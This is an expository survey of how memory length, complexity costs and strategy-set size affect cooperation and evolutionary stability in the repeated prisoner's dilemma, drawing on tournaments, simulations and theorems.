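Partner strategies exist at every recall length, so we can't tell from the conditions alone whether populations with longer memories cooperate more. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with one, two or three rounds of recall. Everyone started as a defector, and new strategies appeared one at a time, with each cooperation probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. In most runs, they introduced ten million new strategies. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the strategy that resisted the most newcomers in each run behaved like a partner. Across the costs of cooperation and strengths of selection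 they tried, cooperation was high only when partner strategies were common.

Longer recall led to more cooperation among players who could respond to the order of the other player's moves. The gain was much smaller among players who only counted cooperative actions, and Glynatsi and colleagues called it negligible in an earlier version of the paper. They found the same pattern when players could also consider their own moves.

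Evolved players with two rounds of recall were more likely to punish a defection from the last round than one from the round before. Players who only count moves, without tracking their order, can't make this distinction. The partner conditions don't explain the preference for punishing at once, because they limit only the average of the two probabilities. It arises because random mutation practically never produces a player who cooperates with a probability of exactly 1 after full cooperation. A player who does so 99% of the time still defects occasionally, and among such imperfect partners, those who punish at once are harder to displace.

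Longer memory also changes which strategies are likely to appear. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a small enough amount, partners make up a larger share of all possible strategies than those that sustain mutual defection, and their advantage grows with recall length. A random newcomer is then more likely to be close to a partner. The same is true of counting strategies, so this can't explain why counting players gain less. It also matters less for people, who probably don't choose a new strategy by drawing probabilities at random.

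### When only one player remembers more

In these simulations, everyone has the same recall length. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) instead paired learners with different limits. Some could use memory-one strategies, others only reactive-1 strategies, and others only unconditional ones. Each learner repeatedly tried a random strategy of the permitted kind and tended to keep it if it earned more than the current one. The table shows the row player's average payoff in the donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, when payoffs strongly influenced learning.

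| | Other player is memory-one | Other player is reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-one | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| Reactive | 0.142 | 0.114 |

These payoffs themselves form a prisoner's dilemma. A learner does better by remembering less, whatever the other player remembers, yet two memory-one learners earn more than two reactive ones. Schmid and colleagues explain that a learner with fewer strategies to explore more quickly finds those that defect. A reactive learner defects most of the time if its two probabilities of cooperating are low, while a memory-one learner needs four low probabilities.

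If the cost of cooperation is lower, the dilemma disappears. At c = 0.2, two memory-one learners earn 0.478 each, and one who switched to reactive strategies would get only 0.402. If payoffs have little influence on learning, unconditional learners beat both other kinds. A longer memory can therefore benefit a pair of players without benefiting the one who has it, so we can't assume it will evolve just because it would raise cooperation.

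### Memory on networks

People usually interact with neighbours, colleagues and friends rather than random members of a population. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) place players on a network whose links show who plays with whom and how often. Each player uses the same strategy with all neighbours in a repeated donation game. From time to time, a randomly chosen player copies a neighbour, favouring those who earn more, or occasionally tries a random strategy. They then calculate how large b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

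They summarise the network in a single number, τ, which is the required b/c if neighbours play only one round. If τ is negative, cooperation cannot evolve in the one-round game. If neighbours play forever without mistakes or randomising, the requirement becomes

(κτ + 1)/(τ + κ),

where κ is 5 for reactive-1 strategies and 529/239, or about 2.2, for memory-one strategies. In general, κ depends on which strategies are available, how often players make mistakes and how long the game lasts, but not on the network. It is also the b/c required in a very large population where everyone meets everyone. The next table gives some examples.

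| Network | One round | Reactive-1 | Memory-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| τ = 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| τ = −3 | Never | Never | 7.2 |
| 50 players who all meet each other (τ = −49) | Never | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Cooperation is easier to sustain on all these networks if players also remember their own last move. κ falls further as players recall more rounds, for both reactive-n and memory-n strategies.

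This advantage depends on three conditions, the first of which is that errors are rare. With any errors at all, reactive-1 strategies that don't randomise lose their whole advantage over the one-round game. With errors, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, so average cooperation does not rise when tit for tat spreads. The available strategies also include the reverse of tit for tat, which rewards defectors as much as tit for tat rewards cooperators. Memory-one strategies keep the advantage when errors are few, but when errors are common, repetition makes cooperation harder than in the one-round game.

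Longer memory also helps only when games are long. If a game is likely to end after a few rounds, players have no long history to use, and short recall does best. As another round becomes more likely, the advantage shifts to players who recall two or three rounds.

Finally, the thresholds assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs barely affect whom players copy. All strategies therefore stay about equally common, including many that no sensible player would keep, so κ measures how the whole set of strategies affects cooperation rather than how well the best ones do. Simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that longer memory also helps when payoffs matter more, but those simulations did not use networks.

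Sun and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view, which they trace to Press and Dyson, that longer memory offers no advantage. The two results are compatible because Press and Dyson compare what one player can earn against a fixed opponent, while Sun and colleagues compare whole populations in which everyone has memory of the same length.

In another network model, by contrast, cooperation declines when memories are too long. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, 2012) models players who use their own and their neighbours' experience to judge how others have behaved, but can process only their last h interactions. Cooperation does not last if h is too small, can become widespread when h is about 5 to 10, and declines again at higher values. A working paper with the same title describes three types of player (altruists,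 defectors and conditional cooperators) and finds that cooperation depends on the combination of local interaction, reputation and limited memory, none of which is enough alone.

In this model, a larger h gives players more evidence about their neighbours, but the three types stay the same. Longer recall in Sun and colleagues' model gives players many new strategies to choose from. The extra evidence from a larger h might do harm if much of it is out of date, for instance because a neighbour has since changed type.

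Strategies can also make better use of the past in ways other than lengthening recall. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) proposes a low-complexity rule called CORE and reports that it promoted cooperation more than strategies with limited memory did.

### Why Axelrod's tournaments favoured a simple rule

Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both of Axelrod's tournaments, which seemed to show that players need very little memory. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63, and each entry also played a copy of itself and a player who chose at random. Matches in the second tournament had five different lengths, averaging 151 rounds, and players did not know the lengths in advance, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round. Axelrod credited the wins to the fact that a tit-for-tat player never defects first, retaliates,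 forgives, does not try to outscore the opponent, and follows a rule that is easy to understand.

When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times, tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, averaging 2.88 points per round. A more complicated entry by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31% and averaged 2.86. Some strategies choose at random, so Axelrod's tournament could have had a different winner.

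A player using Borufsen's strategy mostly plays tit for tat, but tries to break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, they also check whether the opponent seems to be playing randomly or defecting most of the time, and if so, they switch to defecting. These precautions helped little in a field where players cooperated in 75% of moves. Many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and designed strategies that would cooperate with it.

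Knight and colleagues then gave players a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. Cooperation fell to 65%, and Borufsen's entry finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, who might have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

Tit for tat usually still won when players made no mistakes. Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from the Axelrod library that had not been in the original tournament and added every combination of one to four of them to the original field. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. The original entries made up more than 90% of the field in all the tournaments.

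### A long memory has to be used well

When the field is more varied, theory gives some reason to expect longer memory to help. Li and Kendall (2013), in *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, rate a strategy by the probability that it is a best response to an arbitrary opponent. They prove that for any strategy with limited recall, some strategy with longer recall has a higher probability. The proof doesn't show that most strategies with longer recall are better. Their measure also ignores replies that are nearly the best, which may be all that a player needs to win a tournament.

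Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to keep their results from depending on which strategies happened to be entered. They ran competitions among all deterministic strategies that use a given number of each player's recent moves. Each strategy started with 100 copies, matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and higher-scoring strategies had more copies in the next generation.

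There are 32 strategies that remember one move from each player, counting different opening moves. Always defect won the ordinary tournament among them, but died out in the evolving version once the players it exploited were gone. Grim trigger, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift did well.

There are 1,024 strategies that remember the player's own last move and the opponent's last two. The winner cooperates twice and then plays win-stay lose-shift, except that it keeps defecting if the opponent has just defected twice. Remembering the extra round fixes win-stay lose-shift's weakness against players who always defect. When Mathieu and Delahaye added tit for tat to these 1,024 strategies, it finished 13th. A strategy that plays tit for tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, and then defects forever, finished first.

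Players in these competitions made no mistakes, which helped the winning strategy. If two players use it and one defects by accident, they never both cooperate in the same round again. They end up repeating the cycle CD, DD, DC, DD, which gives each an average payoff of 1.75 per round. Two players using ordinary win-stay lose-shift would be cooperating again after two rounds.

Mathieu and Delahaye conclude that it helps to use information from before the last move, but one of their experiments shows that a longer memory does little good by itself. They drew 5,000 strategies at random from those that use the last two, three, four or five moves of both players, and added 21 that people had designed or that had emerged from earlier competitions. The top four strategies were all among the 21 added. Most rules for using five rounds of history are bad, so the benefits of a long memory depend on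 finding a good rule.

### Training strategies to win

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used computers to search for strong strategies. They started with several kinds of strategy, including lookup tables, automata and small neural networks. They scored each one against a large collection of opponents, kept the best, varied them and repeated the process, typically for 500 generations. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The top eleven strategies were all trained. The table shows a selection.

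| Strategy | What the player's move depends on | Rank | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained lookup table | Opponent's first two moves, both players' last two | 1 | 2.955 |
| Trained automaton | One of 16 states | 3 | 2.952 |
| Trained probabilities | Opponent's first move, both players' last move | 6 | 2.912 |
| Trained automaton | One of 4 states | 8 | 2.910 |
| Trained memory-one | Both players' last move | 10 | 2.901 |
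| DBS, designed by people | An analysis of the opponent's behaviour | 12 | 2.857 |
| Defect for ever after the second defection | Whether the opponent has defected twice | 14 | 2.844 |

Extra memory helped, but good design mattered about as much. The lookup table averaged 0.054 points more than the trained memory-one strategy, which averaged 0.044 more than the best strategy designed by people. Tit for tat did not make the top fifteen and won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

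The trained memory-one strategy is roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It never defects first and forgives about half of an opponent's one-sided defections, but it always defects again after defecting against a cooperator. An opponent who tries to restore cooperation may therefore lose points for several rounds, whereas tit-for-tat would return to cooperation at once. When Harper and colleagues allowed only one round of recall and no randomising, training produced grim trigger, which is even harsher.

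The opponent's opening moves were especially useful, and lookup tables that included them generally did better than those that did not. Using the opening moves throughout a match requires unlimited recall, but an automaton only needs to remember which of a few possible openings occurred. A strategy that defects for ever after the second defection also requires unlimited recall but few states. Both kinds of strategy did well, which suggests that remembering a few old facts can help.

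The ranking changed when players had a 5% chance of making a mistake on each move. DBS, which was designed to handle mistakes, came first with 2.573 points, ahead of a neural network (2.534) and a 16-state automaton (2.515) that Harper and colleagues had trained with mistakes. The lookup table that won without mistakes dropped out of the top fifteen, as did the trained memory-one strategy. A defection in the previous two rounds might be an accident, a test or a punishment, and a table of recent moves often isn't enough to distinguish these. DBS handles this better, but it takes about six times as long to run as the automaton and did not win when the error rate was 1%.

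### How much depends on the field

The trained strategies had an advantage over human entrants in Axelrod's tournaments because they had practised against many of the opponents they later met. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. Their results show that a strategy can use several rounds of memory to exploit a known set of opponents, but they don't show that it would do equally well against unfamiliar ones.

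Knight and colleagues' largest tournament provides a partial test, because it combined the 63 original entries with 209 strategies from the library. The trained lookup table came first again, with an average score of 2.802. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Some of the original entries did better when players made mistakes, and the best of them finished fifth with a 1% error rate and third with 5%.

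The next table shows how tit for tat did in different fields.

| Source | Field | Chance of a mistake | Rank of tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | Axelrod's 63 entries | None | 1st |
| Knight and colleagues | The same 63 entries | 1% | Below 10th |
| Knight and colleagues | The 63 entries and those from a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin | None | 4th |
| Mathieu and Delahaye | Tit for tat and 1,024 strategies using three past moves | None | 13th |
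| Harper and colleagues | 176 strategies | None | Below 15th |
| Knight and colleagues | 272 strategies | None | Below 16th |

A few opponents can largely determine the ranking. Axelrod found that he could predict almost all of the differences in entries' overall scores from their results against just five of the others, and in the rerun those five still accounted for 96% of the variation. Even a strategy that wins in a very large field may not win in another. One that Mathieu and Delahaye discovered won an evolutionary competition among 2,048 strategies but came only 16th in a different field of 66.

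The lessons people draw from tournaments also depend on which strategies enter. Axelrod advised players not to be envious and to keep things simple. Knight and colleagues find that the winners of their largest tournament fit different principles better, including being a little envious, being clever and adapting to how much others cooperate. The winners cooperate with each other but exploit weaker players, which helps them only if there are enough weak players.

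The best use of memory also depends on what counts as success. When Harper and colleagues trained strategies to take over a population rather than to score the most points, two of the resulting strategies used a "handshake", a short sequence of moves for recognising copies of themselves. These two won many of their matches in the 176-strategy tournament, but neither was among the fifteen highest scorers.

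## Why no strategy is safe from every invader

A strategy that takes over a population may still be displaced later. Game theorists test this by asking what happens when a few newcomers with a different strategy enter a population in which everyone plays the same way. If players make no mistakes and the game is likely enough to continue, no strategy can keep out every sequence of newcomers. When using more memory lowers a player's payoff, some strategies become safer and others more vulnerable, and theorists disagree widely about which outcomes then last.

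### Two tests of stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if its players earn more than any newcomers who are rare enough. When newcomers are rare, nearly all matches are against established players, so newcomers who earn less than established players in those matches cannot spread. If both earn the same in those matches, established players must earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against each other. Neutral stability also allows these last two payoffs to be equal, so newcomers may do as well as established players but not better.

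Tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable, because newcomers who always cooperate earn as much as the established players. But at δ = 0.9 it is neutrally stable, because a newcomer can match its payoff only by cooperating with tit for tat in every round. Such newcomers also cooperate with each other, so nobody earns more than 3.

### Look-alikes

Ties like this are unavoidable because most of the histories a strategy covers never occur when its players meet each other. Changing the action after one of these histories produces a look-alike, a different strategy that makes the same moves and earns the same payoff as the original in every match among players using either one.

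Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) prove the result stated in their title, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. A pure strategy is one that never randomises. Brembs (1996) outlines their argument in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, and it shows that a look-alike may not need luck to spread. Suppose a population of tit-for-tat players includes a few who play tit for two tats, and mutation keeps introducing a few who play suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the other player. Tit for tat and the suspicious players retaliate in alternation, so tit for tat earns 2.37 against them at δ = 0.9. Tit for two tats overlooks the first defection and earns 2.7. Both earn 3 in all other matches, so tit for two tats spreads.

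According to Brembs, the theorem holds if δ is above the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). This threshold is 1/3 when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the theorem to strategies that randomise.

If tit for two tats replaces tit for tat, players still cooperate. Indirect invasions threaten cooperation more. In an indirect invasion, a look-alike spreads by chance and allows a third strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. Indirect invasions can also lead from defection to cooperation, as in the second of these examples from García and van Veelen. The last row gives the share that the look-alike needs at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9.

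| | Cooperation to defection | Defection to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Established strategy | Tit for tat | Always defect |
| Look-alike | Always cooperate | Suspicious tit for tat |
| Strategy that then spreads | Always defect | Cooperate twice, then copy the other player |
| Share the look-alike needs | 44% | 10% |

In the second case, suspicious players would respond to cooperation, but no defector offers it. A newcomer who cooperates twice earns slightly less against the defectors (0.81 instead of 1) but earns 2.7 against suspicious players.

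*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, a path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium. Neutral stability therefore protects against a newcomer with an immediate advantage, but not against one that gains an advantage after a look-alike has spread.

The argument depends on some histories never occurring. If players sometimes make mistakes, every history can occur, and a look-alike may no longer earn the same as the original. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every history.

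### Cycles in simulations

García and van Veelen simulated populations of automata with no limit on the number of states. Every player began as a defector. In each generation, random pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and strategies with higher payoffs had more copies in the next generation. Mutations occasionally added or deleted a state, or changed an action or a transition. In runs with 512 and 1,024 players and δ = 0.75, the populations repeatedly moved from defection to cooperation and back.

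To find out why, García and van Veelen tracked which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and checked by computer whether each was a best response to itself. Large populations spent almost all their time at equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves away from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

The theorem covers all deterministic strategies, including some that no computer could play, so García and van Veelen argue that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles. They also cite earlier simulations that represented strategies differently. Axelrod used tables based on the last three rounds and found cycles within 150 generations. Kristian Lindgren found cycles with up to five moves of memory, even when players sometimes made mistakes. Other simulations stopped too early to show whether cooperation would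 collapse.

The cycles do not determine the average level of cooperation, because a population may spend much longer in one phase than in the other. García and van Veelen think the average depends more on which new strategies tend to appear than on how sophisticated those strategies are.

### Breaking the ties with a price

Subtracting a penalty from a strategy's payoff for each state it has would break many of these ties. Against tit for tat, always cooperate earns the same with one state fewer, so the penalty would favor it and it would no longer have to spread by chance. Unused punishment states would therefore disappear faster. In a population of defectors, the penalty would instead hinder suspicious tit for tat, whose second state gains it nothing.

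Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, gives an early example from games of fixed length. The cooperation that evolved in Ho's simulations broke down when Ho penalized automata for their size, but not for switching states. One likely reason is that a grim-trigger player who never has to punish never switches states, so keeping the threat brings no penalty. van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, caution that Ho's runs lasted only 100 generations, which seems too short for strong conclusions about how often cooperation begins and ends.

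Any positive payoff penalty per state provably makes always defect evolutionarily stable, with a minimum population share that any newcomer must exceed before it can spread. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, this share is at least 5.6%, however small the penalty.

Models with costly states differ in their costs and their tests for stability, and they lead to different conclusions about whether defection always wins in the end. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, find that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are stable, which in the prisoner's dilemma means lasting cooperation. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, finds that only always defect is stable. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, finds a wide range of stable outcomes between these extremes.

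| Model | How states count | Test of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Binmore and Samuelson | Only if payoffs tie against both the established strategy and the newcomer | Modified evolutionary stability |
| Volij | As soon as payoffs tie against the established strategy | Evolutionary stability |
| Cooper | A price per state, subtracted from the average payoff | Neutral stability |
| van Veelen and García | A price per state, subtracted from the discounted payoff | Neutral stability and indirect invasion |

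### When the tie-breaker applies

Binmore and Samuelson, like Volij, use long-run average payoffs and count states only to break ties. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of defectors. Against a defector, tit for tat and always defect both average 1, because tit for tat's loss in the first round does not affect the long-run average. Volij breaks this tie by the number of states, so always defect wins with one state instead of two. Binmore and Samuelson first compare payoffs against the newcomers. Tit for tat averages 3 against them and always defect averages 1, so tit for tat can invade.

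Binmore and Samuelson's test rules out other inefficient outcomes for a similar reason. A newcomer can make an unexpected move to check whether the other player is also a newcomer. If so, they cooperate from then on; otherwise, the newcomer goes back to playing as the established players do. This takes extra states, but it does not lower the newcomer's average payoff if the established players eventually forgive the unexpected move. If one round of punishment is enough to deter defection, one strategy that passes the test is tat for tit, which is win-stay lose-shift with an opening defection.

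Volij objects that a strategy can pass Binmore and Samuelson's stability test without being an equilibrium strategy. Suppose players can choose only between two automata. One has three states and cooperates until the opponent has defected twice, then defects forever. The other has two states and defects until the opponent cooperates, then cooperates forever. If everyone uses the three-state automaton, any player could switch to the two-state one and get the same average payoff with less memory. The three-state automaton still passes the test because two players with the two-state automaton would defect against each other forever.

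Swinkels and Samuelson (2003) attribute the difference between the two tests to the order of limits. Suppose tit-for-tat newcomers make up a share x of a population of defectors, and each state in a strategy lowers its player's payoff by λ. Tit-for-tat players average 1 + 2x − 2λ and defectors average 1 − λ, so tit for tat does better if x is more than λ/2. Any fixed share of newcomers can therefore spread if λ is small enough, as in Binmore and Samuelson's test. If λ is fixed instead, newcomers die out when their share is small enough, as in Volij's. When λ is 0.01, tit for tat needs more than 0.5% of the population, which is more than five players out of 1,000 or 500 out of 100,000. Which test is the better guide depends on how small λ is and how many newcomers might appear together.

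### Ties that a price leaves in place

Always defect is the only stable strategy in Volij's model because a penalty for each state cannot distinguish between two automata of the same size. Any equilibrium automaton with more than one state has a look-alike of the same size that ignores what the other player does. Binmore and Samuelson call such look-alikes toothless.

One three-state automaton defects twice, then cooperates, and goes back to the start if the other player defects. A look-alike defects twice and then cooperates whatever happens. The two earn the same and have the same number of states, so the look-alike can spread by chance. A player who always defects averages 2.33 per round against the original but 5 against the look-alike. Once look-alikes make up more than a quarter of the population, always defecting averages more than the 3 that the automata earn with each other, even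 before counting the advantage of using two fewer states.

Neutral stability allows a tie of this kind, but evolutionary stability does not. Cooper therefore finds neutrally stable strategies with average payoffs close to any level between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, if the cost is low enough. Volij argues that their results differ because they use different tests of stability. With either form of cost, always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, while a wide range of strategies are neutrally stable.

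Volij also derives permanent defection from a second model, which limits the number of states an automaton can have. Each player sees what a random sample of less than half the population did and chooses a best response to it. An automaton that ignores its opponent is always among the best responses to an automaton with more than one state, so at some point everyone may happen to choose one that ignores its opponent. Always defect is then the only best response, and players who adopt it have no reason to switch.

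Toothless automata are less of a threat if strategies that exploit them keep appearing. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, studies tat for tit with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −1, discounting and a payoff deduction for each state. Always defect is again the only pure strategy stable against arbitrary newcomers. But if a few exploiters are already present, they lower the payoff of toothless players more than that of tat-for-tit players, who punish them. Tat for tit and its look-alikes can then survive as a group. This protection remains as players become very patient and the deduction approaches zero, whereas the share needed to invade always defect falls toward zero.

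### How much cooperation remains

van Veelen and García extend Cooper's result to games with discounting. Every neutrally stable strategy must then begin with at least one defection, so that its punishment states are in use. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, the opening limits players to at most 2.8 instead of 3, before subtracting the cost of states. There are also gaps in the range of payoffs that neutrally stable strategies can reach. None of the cooperative strategies can resist indirect invasions, because toothless look-alikes of the same size are still possible.

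The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), reports that average cooperation can be anywhere between zero and its level without penalties for strategy states, depending on the size of the penalty and the population. Populations therefore do not necessarily spend nearly all their time defecting. In the 2012 simulations, van Veelen and García compared having no penalty with penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per state, and found more cooperation at lower penalties. In an endless game without discounting, they found almost no cooperation at a penalty of 0.1.

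A very small complexity penalty has little effect because suspicious tit for tat still earns almost as much as always defect. Suspicious tit for tat can then become common by chance and allow cooperative strategies to invade, even though no single newcomer could invade alone. In a larger population, chance has less influence and small differences in payoff matter more, so defection is harder to escape. With a penalty of 0.01 and δ = 0.85, cooperation was lower in larger populations.

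Even in the endless game, cooperation did not approach 100% as the payoff deducted for each state fell towards zero, although Binmore and Samuelson's result might suggest it would. Their test excludes strategies with unused states, but when the deduction is very small, such strategies lose almost no extra payoff and can last a long time. Some cooperate only part of the time and permanently punish any departure from their pattern. If a newcomer tries an unexpected move to find others willing to cooperate more often, the established players never cooperate with it again.

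## When a player can keep only a few strategies

A population can contain many strategies even if each member knows only one. The number of strategies a player can store is a separate limit from the number of rounds they can recall. A player who uses Go by Majority takes every past round into account but may know no other rule, while one who recalls only the last round may have 26 different strategies to choose from, even without randomising.

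One stored strategy is enough for a player who always plays the same game against the same known strategy, because at least one best response does not randomise. If the stored strategy is long enough, it can handle several kinds of opponent, for example by testing each one for twenty rounds before choosing a reply. A small strategy set is a problem when an opponent knows what is in it, or when the best strategy differs from game to game.

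### How many strategies it takes to be unpredictable

Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies again, with Ann winning when their choices match. Bob has stored 1,000 strategies and picks one at random before the game. Ann knows all 1,000 but not which one he picked. She can do the following in every round:

1. Cross out every strategy that would have made different moves from Bob's so far.
2. Count how many of the remaining strategies play heads next and how many play tails.
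3. Choose whichever is more common.

Each time Ann guesses wrong, she rules out at least half of the remaining strategies. She can therefore be wrong at most nine times, no matter how long the game lasts or how complicated Bob's strategies are.

*Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (2009) uses this argument to study any strategy set, finite or infinite. Neyman and Okada measure a set by ψ(t), the number of its strategies that an opponent could tell apart within the first t rounds. The table gives examples for games with two actions.

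| Strategy set | ψ(t) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 stored strategies | At most 1,000 |
| Defect for ever after the other player's kth defection, for every k | About t |
| Every fixed sequence of moves that ignores the other player | 2ᵗ |
| Every possible strategy | 2 to the power (2ᵗ − 1) |

The last formula gives only 128 strategies for three rounds, because it leaves out what a strategy does after histories that the strategy would never bring about.

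Ann makes at most log₂ ψ(t) wrong guesses in t rounds. If the strategy set is infinite, she divides the game into blocks and uses a new list for each. If log₂ ψ(t) becomes negligible compared with t, Bob can guarantee himself no more than he would get by announcing each action in advance. In matching pennies, this means he loses almost every round. A strategy set that grows like t², or any other fixed power of t, is therefore too small for him to guarantee himself more.

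Bob can do better if his set grows exponentially. When ψ(t) grows like 2^(γt), his moves have at most γ bits of entropy per round on average. Entropy measures unpredictability. A fair coin flip has 1 bit, an action the opponent can foresee has 0, and a coin that lands heads 11% of the time has about half a bit.

Suppose Bob's limit is half a bit per round. If he uses the 11% coin in every round, Ann always chooses tails and wins 0.78 per round on average. He does better by flipping a fair coin in every second round and playing predictably in the others, which reduces his average loss to 0.5. Neyman and Okada's theorem implies that no strategy set with this growth rate can guarantee him a smaller average loss. They also prove that a player can reach the limit using only fixed sequences of moves, so Bob doesn't need to respond to Ann.

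The number of strategies a player can keep affects punishment levels only in games where a player benefits from being unpredictable, so it makes no difference to them in the prisoner's dilemma.

Neyman and Okada apply their measure to players whose recall grows during the game. In matching pennies, if Bob's recall in round t stays below about half of log₂ t, his strategy set grows too slowly and he loses almost every round. If it stays above 2 log₂ t, he can reduce his average loss to zero, even though Ann remembers everything. The two thresholds are about 10 and 40 rounds after a million rounds, and about 15 and 60 after a billion. Bob needs to remember only a tiny, shrinking share of the past, because a player with short recall can still follow a very long random sequence. If both players' recall grows fast enough in this sense, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with unlimited recall.

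### One rule for two games

A small strategy set has a different drawback when players face more than one game. Suppose Ann and Bob play the usual prisoner's dilemma and a second game that is the same except that T is 8. In the second game, taking turns exploiting each other is better than cooperating, because each player averages 4 instead of 3.

| What they do | Usual game | Game with T = 8 | Total for each player |
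|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Take turns in both | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Use a separate rule for each | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If they have room for only one rule, they do best by taking turns in both games, and each earns 0.5 less than with two rules. This compares what the pair can earn by acting together, not what they can sustain in equilibrium. But if more than two thirds of their games are the usual kind, the best single rule is to cooperate in both.

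The loss also depends on what counts as one rule. Suppose both players use tit for tat but can choose a different opening move for each game. They keep cooperating in the usual game if both open with cooperation, and they take turns cooperating in the other game if only Ann does. Each player then gets the full 7 while storing only one set of responses.

In *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, Bednar and Page (2005) model this kind of sharing. Each player has one automaton for all their games but can start it in a different state for each game. For example, a player with the two-state automaton for grim trigger can also play always defect by starting in the punishment state. But no two-state automaton can play both grim trigger and tit for tat, because a tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation when the opponent does, while a grim-trigger player never returns to it.

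In their main example, men and women in two villages go out in pairs to gather food. Pairs in the first village play a fishing game and a harvesting game, and pairs in the second play the same fishing game and a picking game. The table lists the man's payoff first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the woman defects | Only the man defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 4, 4 | −2, 6 | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |
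| Harvesting | 2, 2 | −2, 10 | 10, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Picking | 4, 2 | 0, 4 | 6, 2 | 2, 0 |

Fishing is a prisoner's dilemma, and harvesting rewards players who take turns. In the first village, tit for tat with two different openings therefore works for both games. In the picking game, the pair earns the most when the man always defects and the woman always cooperates. She has no reason to defect too, because her payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

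The woman in the second village therefore needs a state in which she keeps cooperating with a man who defects. To protect cooperation in the fishing game, she needs two other states, one in which she cooperates until he defects and one in which she punishes him. Two states would be enough for either game alone, but she needs three to play both well. When Bednar and Page simulated players with two states, those in the second village played the picking game well but defected in the fishing game, earning 2 each instead of 4.

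The model includes six games. Two states are enough for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff in each game separately, in nine of the fifteen pairs, and in five of the twenty groups of three. Even three states are not enough for the group that combines the prisoner's dilemma with the picking game and its mirror image, in which the woman always defects.

The other games also affected how players cooperated. When the prisoner's dilemma was the only game, everyone cooperated in 90% of simulations, some with grim trigger and others with tit for tat. Players who also had a game that rewarded taking turns cooperated only with tit for tat. If the other game gave both players their highest payoff when both defected, they cooperated only with grim trigger, which shares its punishment state with always defect.

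In larger collections, the most common games had the most influence. Bednar and Page gave players ten games, five of them prisoner's dilemmas. In more than 70% of simulations, players reached the cooperative outcome over 70% of the time. When Bednar and Page replaced two of the prisoner's dilemmas with games that rewarded mutual defection, players reached the cooperative outcome more than half the time in only three of 50 simulations.

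Bednar and Page suggest this could explain some cultural differences. They cite an experiment in which members of the Orma, one of fifteen small societies in a larger project, decided how much to contribute to a common pot. The Orma compared the game to the *harambee*, a local custom in which households pay towards a road or school, and gave 58% on average. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that the Orma lacked room for a second rule. They may have thought the same obligation applied in both cases.

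### Habits that people carry between games

Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, tested these ideas with 212 students. Some played one game with one partner, while others played two different games side by side, each with a different partner. All of them played 200 rounds, and after that each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. The students could see all earlier moves on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain the results.

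The next table shows how often players reached the best joint outcome in each game.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Best joint outcome | Played alone | Played with another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10, 7, 4, 2 | Both cooperate | 56% | 41% |
| Strong alternation | 14, 7, 5, 4 | Take turns | 71% | 45% |
| Weak alternation | 11, 7, 5, 4 | Take turns | 36% | 24% |
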